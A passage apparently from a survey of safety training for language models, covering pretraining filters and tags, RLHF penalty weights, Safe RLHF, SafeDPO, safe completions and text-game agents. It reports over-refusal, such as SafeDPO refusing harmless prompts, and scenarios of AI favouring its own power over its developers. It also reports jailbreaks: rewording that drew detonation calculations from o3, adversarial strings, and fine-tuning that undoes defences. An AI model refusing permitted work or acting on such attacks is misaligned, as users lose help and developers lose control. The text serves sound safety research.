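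Before any fine-tuning, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. Instruction tuning that included refusals then brought both close to zero, so a developer who tested only at that point would have seen no benefit from the changes to pretraining. The benefit reappeared after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning, and its average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks.

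| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that score 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not given |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags added | about 8% | not given |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than doing nothing. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to see harmful requests to learn how to respond to them. They also suggest that the moral articles teach the model why something is harmful. That may be so, but a simpler explanation is that the articles gave the model more examples of people refusing harmful requests, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

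The tags have to be added early. When the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. SafeBeam works while the model is generating text, so any part of the improvement that depends on it is lost when someone downloads the weights and doesn't run SafeBeam, as would happen with an output filter.

The benchmark averages hardly changed, though these models are so weak that a loss would be hard to see. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, they scored between 27% and 29%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers found no rise in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although elsewhere in the paper they mention a modest effect on helpfulness.

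They also propose that anyone who releases a pretraining dataset publish a safety report card with it. The card would show how many pages received each harm score and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur per million tokens. Outsiders could then judge a claim such as "filtered for safety" without access to the corpus.

### When to begin

*Safety Pretraining* applied its changes from the first token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), tested whether a later start would be better. They trained models of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training, and until then each model trained only on safe pages. One further model trained only on safe pages throughout. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without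 tags.

Under standard decoding, which draws each token from the ten most likely, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest and the safe-only model was the least safe. The pattern was much the same after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, which again contained nothing harmful, the model that started at 20% was the safest. With SafeBeam, however, starting at 0% was best at every stage. The researchers think that SafeBeam needs a strong link between the marker and harmful text, which takes a long time to build up. Linear probes support this, since the model's activations separated safe pages from unsafe ones more cleanly the earlier the tags were introduced.

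The results differed again for attacks in which an algorithm searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. Under standard decoding, the start time made no noticeable difference. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than those that started at 0% or had only safe data. A developer therefore needs to decide how the model will generate text and which kind of failure matters most before picking a start time.

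| Interventions begin after | Average benchmark accuracy | TriviaQA | Average of the other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never (safe pages only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Starting early did not reduce capability on these tests. The earliest start had a small advantage, which came mostly from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Starting early also made the models answer ordinary harmless requests slightly more often under standard decoding, but slightly less often with SafeBeam.

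The main weakness of the experiment is that a model that starts earlier also sees more rewritten text and more refusals, so timing and quantity change together. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the quantity, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own. To separate the two, someone would have to give each model the same amount of this text at different times.

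### When removal works

The case against filtering alone has so far concerned models that comply with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether filtering can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, specifically biology relevant to biological weapons.

The filter has two stages. First, a large language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software searched the corpus for them. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest, using less than 1% of the computation that training the model required. For most of pretraining, the researchers filtered more strictly, dropping every document the search had flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier only in one version of the final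 stage of pretraining, where it kept many harmless scientific texts that the search had flagged.

The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. They did no better than chance on a test of the dangerous material that scored each possible answer separately. Most of this gap in knowledge remained after the long malicious fine-tuning described earlier. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material.

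But the filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool may still be dangerous. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than additional steps, since the original dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The tests used only multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, and did not measure whether anyone could make a weapon with the model's help.

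Li, Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite for toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried to make each model less toxic. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Another was steering, which shifts some of the model's activations away from toxicity as it writes, without changing its parameters. The table shows the models' average toxicity, from 0 to 100, when they continued a set of test prompts.

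| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan data made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. The reduction was under two points for supervised fine-tuning, which is little reason to add 4chan to a corpus, but more than 11 points for DPO. Strong steering looks best, but it also made the model with 4chan data noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Toxicity in the steered models was lowest at around 10% 4chan data and rose at higher shares. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

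Their explanation has to do with how models store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. In a toy model with only four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model that has seen little of it will store it close to unrelated concepts, and pushing toxicity down will damage those as well. The toy experiment makes this plausible. In Olmo-1B, the researchers showed that probes could detect toxicity more accurately after training on 4chan data, which fits the explanation but does not measure the overlap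 directly.

O'Brien and colleagues try to reconcile these findings using much the same distinction as earlier, between dangerous knowledge and toxic tendencies. Precise scientific facts occur in few documents, so a filter can keep them from the model, but a model can pick up a tendency to insult people or go along with bad requests from almost any text. They also found that filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* did not consistently resist malicious fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

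The distinction seems right, although the experiments behind it also differ in model size, filter and test. It means a developer should consider deleting detailed laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens, but keep much of the abusive text and mask, tag or rewrite it.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Some harmful outputs have no obvious counterpart in web text that a filter could catch. A model may deceive its developers or resist being shut down partly because it was trained on science fiction and research papers about AI that does these things. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by varying the amount of text about good and bad AI behaviour in models' training data.

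Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 short scenarios based on texts about AI safety. Each gives an AI two possible actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning that it serves the AI's own goals or power against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For each of 2,671 scenarios, other language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, stories and lecture transcripts, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI chooses well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The remaining scenarios had no matching documents, to test whether any effect would carry over to them.

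The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, with one of the two sets of documents making up roughly 1% of the data. For comparison, they trained one model with nothing added and another on a corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
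|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to scenarios without matching documents. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so a 45% rate of misaligned choices may reflect little more than a lack of preference.

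The effect persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one, which resembles the 4chan result.

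A developer can use this method without restarting pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, the fine-tuned model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% when the documents ran through the whole of pretraining. The late version needed about a tenth as many documents and reduced capability less. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 47%, compared with 45% for the full version. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. The test also used two-option questions, and choosing the right option is very different from behaving well over a long task with real tools.

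The method did not reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a tag. During midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they taught a 120-billion-parameter model a new word for a quarantine mode. About 300 million tokens of documents explained that an AI in this mode may behave badly so that researchers can study it, and that it behaves normally everywhere else.

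The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the new word in its instructions. When they tested it without the word, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, against 49% for a model that had seen the same instructions but not the documents. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. Harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over.

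The results did not replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. In the 120-billion-parameter model, prompts that resembled the fine-tuning instructions brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the new word. A simpler method, inoculation prompting, did at least as well and requires no change to pretraining. The developer tells the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use.

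## Penalties in fine-tuning and how strong to make them

During pretraining, a penalty acts on text that other people wrote, but in fine-tuning it can act on each of the model's own replies. The developer then has to choose the penalty weight, λ, which sets how much a unit of harm counts against a unit of helpfulness. If λ is too low, the model keeps giving harmful replies, and if it is too high, every mistake by the harm classifier has a large effect on training.

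### What the penalty weight does

Suppose a reward model gives each reply *y* a reward *r* for helpfulness, and a grader gives it a harm score *h*. The simplest penalised reward is *r* − λ*h*. Developers rarely train on it alone, because a model that pursues any reward too far starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They therefore also charge the model for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The full objective to maximise is

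$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-\lambda h(y)\big]\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀(*y*) is the reply's probability under the reference model and π(*y*) its probability under the model in training, both for the same request. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

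The best policy has an exact formula. Moving everything inside one logarithm gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\lambda h(y))/\beta}}$$

The denominators do not add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, *Z*, turns them into a proper set of probabilities, π\*. The objective then equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Training cannot change *Z*, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means that π equals π\*:

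$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\lambda h(y))/\beta}}{Z}$$

Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward and falls with its harm score. Dividing by *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into parked cars, and the model has only three possible replies. Safe help is a general overview of common methods (*r* = 1, *h* = 0). Harmful help is a set of working instructions, which raters find more useful (*r* = 1.5, *h* = 1). A refusal scores 0 on both. With β at 0.5 and λ at 2, harmful help has a value of 0.5 × e⁻¹ = 0.18 before rescaling, safe help 0.3 × e² = 2.22, and the refusal 0.2. The total is 2.60, so harmful help has a final probability of 7%.

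| Reply | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe help | 30% | 18% | 59% | 85% | 92% |
| Harmful help | 50% | 81% | 36% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Refusal | 20% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

Without a penalty, training makes this model more harmful, because detailed instructions earn a higher reward. Raising the penalty weight λ from 2 to 4 changes the mix of replies only slightly but makes harmful help about 50 times rarer. This reduction may matter little for advice on car theft but would matter a great deal for advice on nerve agents.

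The refusal rate stays low in the table because the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose it wrongly gives safe help a harm score of 0.25. At λ = 4, the penalty then cancels the whole reward for safe help, and refusals rise from 8% to 40%. Harmful help also rises, from 0.1% to 0.7%, because it gains some of the probability that safe help loses. The same grading error produces 17% refusals at λ = 2 and 83% at λ = 8, so a stronger penalty requires a more accurate grader.

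The weight on drift, β, matters as much as λ. If β is 1 instead of 0.5, the probability of harmful help is still 3.9% at λ = 4. A published value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without β and the scales of the reward and the harm score.

No finite λ brings the probability of a harmful reply to zero, but the weight needed for a strict target is smaller than one might expect. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, prove a bound for harm scores that are simply 0 or 1. To keep the total probability of harmful replies below ε, it is enough that

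$$\lambda \;\ge\; (r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

where δ is the least probability that the reference model gives to safe replies, taken over all requests. For the car example, δ is 0.5 and the rewards span 1.5. A target of one harmful reply in a thousand then calls for a λ of about 5 (the exact answer for these three replies is 4.2), and one in a million calls for about 8.4. But this is a result about the best possible policy under a perfect grader. Actual training can stop well short of that policy, especially for replies that the model rarely writes.

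### Setting a limit instead of a weight

The right λ also depends on the model. Keeping harmful help to 5% in the example takes a λ of about 2.2. If the reference model had started with 5% harmful help and 75% safe help, a λ of 0.6 would have been enough. A developer can avoid guessing by setting the acceptable level of harm and letting the training procedure find λ.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training against a reward model built from people's rankings. Annotators marked a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

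From these data the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost is positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones. They would have liked to require a cost of zero or less for every reply, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. The training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

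where θ stands for the model's parameters, *J_R* is the average reward, and *J_C* is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. This expression is a Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a limit into a penalty. The software alternates between updating the model with the current λ and updating λ by the rule

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

in which α sets the speed of adjustment. In the third round of training, the researchers set the limit at an average cost of −3, with α at 0.04 and λ starting at 1. If the recent average were −1, it would exceed the limit by 2, and λ would rise to 1.08. An average of −5 would lower λ to 0.92. The penalty therefore grows while the model is too harmful and relaxes once it is within the limit, which leaves more room for helpfulness.

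Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and from the second round added prompts written to provoke harmful replies. The share of replies that annotators considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original, so it probably had not simply learned to refuse.

Safe RLHF also tested seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness, weights of 5 and above sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the moving λ, as judged by GPT-4. These results are weak evidence against fixed weights in general because, by the formula above, any limit on average harm corresponds to some fixed λ that produces the same best policy. The advantage of Safe RLHF must then come from the path that training takes, or from a good weight that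 the seven trials missed. Its practical benefit is that a developer can set a limit on harm without running a series of trials to find the right weight.

An average can also hide bad cases. If 99 replies each have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of +20, the average is about −2.8, well under a limit of zero. *HC-RLHF* (2025) therefore replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and *RAD* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

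Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the moving λ itself, which they say makes training unstable. They keep λ fixed but apply the penalty only while the average cost is over the limit:

$$J_R-\lambda\,\max(0,\,J_C)$$

The researchers prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least *R*max/ε, where *R*max is the largest possible reward. For a largest reward of 1.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, this guarantee requires a λ of at least 150. The researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment, so the proof gives little assurance about the model they trained. The limit also applies to the average, not to each reply. They rejected a limit on each reply because training would then focus on the single worst violation.

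Their evidence about the cost model is more troubling for Safe RLHF. In one test prompt, a novelist wanted a character to pick a lock realistically. The reply said that nobody can do so without a lockpick, and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model gave this harmless answer a harm score of 0.80. It gave 0.70 to a reply that refused to help someone get into government databases and called the idea dangerous. The scores were probably high because the model is sensitive to words such as "lockpick" and "dangerous".

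Pandit and colleagues also blame the use of comparisons. When a cost model learns from pairs of replies, one has to count as more harmful even if both are harmless. Six replies to the same prompt yield 15 comparisons but only six labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and cause the model to classify a safe reply as unsafe. The researchers trained their own cost model on labels alone. Of 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model, human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94, so it must have flagged more than 600 safe replies. The prompts came from the researchers' own test set, which included many sensitive words in harmless settings, so the error rate on safe replies to ordinary requests is probably lower.

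On 1,172 prompts, human judges slightly preferred the model with both changes to the Safe RLHF model. Its win rate was 0.54 for helpfulness and 0.59 for harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win. Since the cost model and the penalty changed together, developers cannot tell from this comparison which change helped. The worked example suggests that they should look at the cost model first, because a strong penalty on wrong scores produces refusals however the weight is set.

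### Penalties without a reward model

Unlike both of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of replies, so it doesn't need a reward model, a cost model or a large supply of freshly written replies. Without the penalty, solving the earlier formula for the reward of a reply gives β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for every reply to a request. A model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for each reply, and DPO adjusts those probabilities until the better reply in each pair has the higher implied reward.

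Kim and colleagues adapt this to a complete ban, in which a harmful reply has a reward of minus infinity. The formula then gives it a probability of exactly zero. Nobody can put an infinite reward into a training run, but the ban implies that any safe reply beats any harmful one, and a developer can build that ranking into the data:

- If the preferred reply is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred reply is harmful and the other is safe, the two swap places.
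- If both are harmful, the pair is left out.

SafeDPO then minimises the usual DPO loss with one addition. For a pair with a preferred reply *y_w* and a rejected reply *y_l*, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}-\Delta\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin Δ applies only when one reply is safe and the other harmful. With Δ at 0, the loss starts to flatten out as soon as the safe reply has the higher implied reward. With Δ at 10, it keeps pushing the two apart until the gap is about 10. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the best possible policy, and found that safety was high at every value they tried from 0 to 20. At 50, helpfulness suffered.

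The experiment used about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project for training and XSTest for testing. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the replies.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmful prompts answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
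| DPO, leaving out pairs with a harmful winner | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Leaving out the bad examples had little effect, much as in pretraining. Swapping the replies in those examples teaches the model that the harmful reply is worse. SafeDPO was the only method in this test that answered every harmful prompt safely, but it refused harmless prompts almost four times as often as Safe RLHF. The formula predicts both results for an infinite penalty. In the car example, if a grader mistakenly flags safe help, the model always refuses.

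Five annotators rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF about equally on 100 questions from the project's own test set. SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, while Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. SafeDPO is much simpler to run, which makes it attractive where a complete ban makes sense and the labels are reliable. Kim and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and mainly on this one dataset.

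A developer who wants a compromise instead of a ban can train on a weighted sum of two DPO losses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weighted sum can miss changes that would improve both. For example, in a model with only two parameters, helpfulness might improve fastest if they change by (4, 0), and harmlessness if they change by (−1, 1). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined step is (3, 0.2). Its dot product with the harmlessness direction is −3 + 0.2 = −2.8, so harmlessness gets worse. A step of (1, 2) would have improved both.

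Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted step and searches nearby for a step that does more for whichever objective is benefiting least. Earlier versions of this idea sometimes overcorrected and favoured the objective the developer cared about less. RACO prevents this by capping each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer chose for it.

Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen and Gemma models, each with about 4 billion parameters, on safety data and compared RACO with two other weighted methods. GPT-5.1 judged the replies and was instructed to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won at least 53% of the time in every comparison. When harmlessness had a weight of 0.8, it lost several comparisons, with a win rate as low as 43%. At such weights, its replies were slightly less harmless and considerably more helpful than those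 of the other methods. This trade-off may not suit someone who gives harmlessness a high weight because the harm is serious.

### From refusals to safe completions

In the car example, safe help was already one of the model's replies. In practice, a model trained on refusals may have learned only to answer a sensitive request in full or decline it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. o3 gave a full set of calculations when the request was worded as a technical exercise, but refused when it began with "Tell me how to". It had learned to judge what the user seemed to intend, and a user can change that impression by rewording the request.

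For GPT-5, OpenAI changed both the policy and the reward. The older policy on illicit behaviour was based on whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The newer one is based on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. It allows a model to describe in general terms how car thieves work but not to explain how to carry out a theft. If the user openly states a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

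Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. A reasoning model receives each request together with the relevant policy and chooses between a full answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. As Reflection AI did for Beam, OpenAI keeps only the answers that pass a judge model and trains on them without the policy text. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

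$$r = \text{helpfulness}\times\text{safety}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal gets little reward because it is unhelpful, but a refusal that points the user to a certified supplier or a safety standard can still get a good reward.

Multiplying the scores removes the need to choose λ, but the reward cannot vary by more than 1, so by the earlier formula the strength of the penalty depends mostly on β. Suppose that in the car example safe help scores 0.6 for helpfulness, the refusal scores 0.1, both are fully safe, and harmful help has a safety score of 0. Harmful help then keeps a probability of 29% if β is 0.5, and 0.4% if β is 0.1. Multiplication also allows a reply near the safety boundary to make up for a lower safety score by being more helpful. A reply with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety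 score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72, more than the 0.6 for fully safe help. A developer who wants a firm boundary would have to make the safety score drop sharply there.

OpenAI compared the two approaches using two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. A model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, with dual-use covering prompts whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on the others about the same, except that malicious prompts about illicit behaviour got slightly more unsafe replies. OpenAI thinks these unsafe replies were less serious than before. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4, but some of that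 gain comes from the new style of refusing, because the scale gives a plain refusal the lowest mark.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
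| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The difference in safety within the controlled pair is small but the gain in helpfulness is large, which is the opposite of what a stronger penalty alone would produce. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is less informative because GPT-5 is more capable in many other ways. On 620 prompts about biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was equal and helpfulness was about half a point higher.

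Safe completions suit subjects where a general answer is harmless but the details are dangerous. They depend on a grader that can distinguish the two, which is harder than recognising a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative and aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A method that scores the model's own replies, such as reinforcement learning, directly lowers the probability of a harmful reply only if the model writes that reply during training. If a reply has a probability of one in a million and the model writes 100,000 replies to the request in training, the chance that it appears at least once is about 10%. The same model would write it about a thousand times if it answered a billion such requests. The problem gets worse as training succeeds, because making a reply less likely also gives the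 penalty fewer chances to act.

Raising λ does not help with a reply that never appears. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, instead train a second model to find such replies. Their method, RePULSe, starts by defining a distribution that favours replies with low rewards:

$$\text{target}(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)\,e^{-k\,r(y)}$$

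The constant *k* sets how strongly the target distribution favours low-reward replies. Suppose the model gives a terrible reply with a reward of −5 once in a thousand times, and otherwise a good one with a reward of 5. With *k* at 1, the terrible reply makes up 96% of the target distribution. The factor π(*y*) keeps the search on replies the model might actually produce, rather than gibberish.

Sampling from this distribution exactly is not feasible, because that would require a score for every possible reply. The second model, called the proposal, learns to imitate it. At each step the proposal writes several replies, and the software weights each by its share in the target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. This corrects for replies that the proposal writes too often or too seldom. The main model meanwhile writes its own replies and learns from the ordinary reward.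 Its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{target}}\big[\log \pi(y)\big]$$

in which the second term is the average log probability that the main model gives to the bad replies. As the main model changes, so does the target, and the proposal has to keep looking for whatever is still likely enough to matter.

Zhao and colleagues chose the plain log probability over the unlikelihood penalty, which becomes too weak to do much about outputs that are already rare. They also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad replies, but it rewarded the least bad reply in each batch and taught the model to write it.

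The researchers first tested RePULSe on a problem small enough to check exactly. DistilGPT2, a very small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with two tokens, so the researchers could add up the probability of every completion that contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. This total fell quickly and then almost stopped falling with standard reinforcement learning, but it kept falling to a much lower level with RePULSe, while the average reward was nearly the same.

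The larger tests used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, which wrote up to 20 and 100 tokens respectively. RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per update, so the researchers gave it half as many updates. It still balanced the average result against the rate of very bad replies better, although with the smaller model it did so only when that rate was low. A version that looked for bad replies among the main model's own samples did less well, which suggests that the separate proposal is worth the extra computation. RePULSe also seemed to resist automated attacks better, but that test covered only 10 prompts.

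The same reward model guided the training and decided which replies were very bad, so both the proposal and the test would have missed any harmful replies it failed to recognise. A developer could check for such replies with a separate grader or with human raters.

RePULSe also depends on training being nearly complete. When the researchers lowered the penalty on drift, so that the model had further to go, standard methods with twice as many updates did much better. Large, well-trained models may also produce bad replies so rarely that the proposal model has almost nothing to learn from at the start, and nobody has yet tested the method at that scale. If it did work there, the developer would have a capable model trained to write the worst replies it could find, and would have to keep it from being stolen or leaked.

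## Penalising the actions of agents

An agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's harmful reply usually does damage through someone who reads it and acts on it. One harmful step in the middle of a long task can matter even if the task ends well. Researchers first tested penalties on such steps in text-adventure games, where they could label the actions in advance. More recent work uses language models that write and run code.

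### Moral labels in text games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text games from the 1980s in which a player types commands and reads what happens. Students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking morally significant events. A minor wrong against others, such as trespassing, counts 1, theft or injury counts 2, and murder counts 3. An agent's immorality score is the sum of these values over one episode of play.

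The games award points for solving puzzles, which often has little to do with behaving well. A player earns three points for squeezing a lizard to death, and loses ten points for either torturing a princess or disturbing a pile of leaves. On routes written by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

In the agent that Hendrycks and colleagues used, a small language model suggests commands and a second network gives each one a Q-value, the estimate of future game reward described earlier. The agent then picks a command at random, strongly favouring those with high Q-values. To discourage immoral commands, the researchers changed the Q-values:

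$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here *c* is the situation, *a* the command and *f* a classifier's harm score for that command. The last factor is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. With γ at 10, the deduction effectively bans flagged commands. This is policy shaping, because it lowers the agent's preference for an action without changing the reward. Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with reward shaping, which deducted 0.5 from the reward after each immoral action. They also ran both methods with a perfect judge, which used the students' labels directly.

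| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping with classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping with perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward shaping with classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping with perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Random commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the classifier cut immorality by 39%, although the paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match these figures. The much better result with a perfect judge suggests the classifier was the main weakness. It answered only 63.4% of questions correctly on a hard test of everyday morality. In Sagar's later experiment on the same games, an agent penalised by a right-or-wrong classifier behaved no better than an unpenalised one, so the gain may not be very robust.

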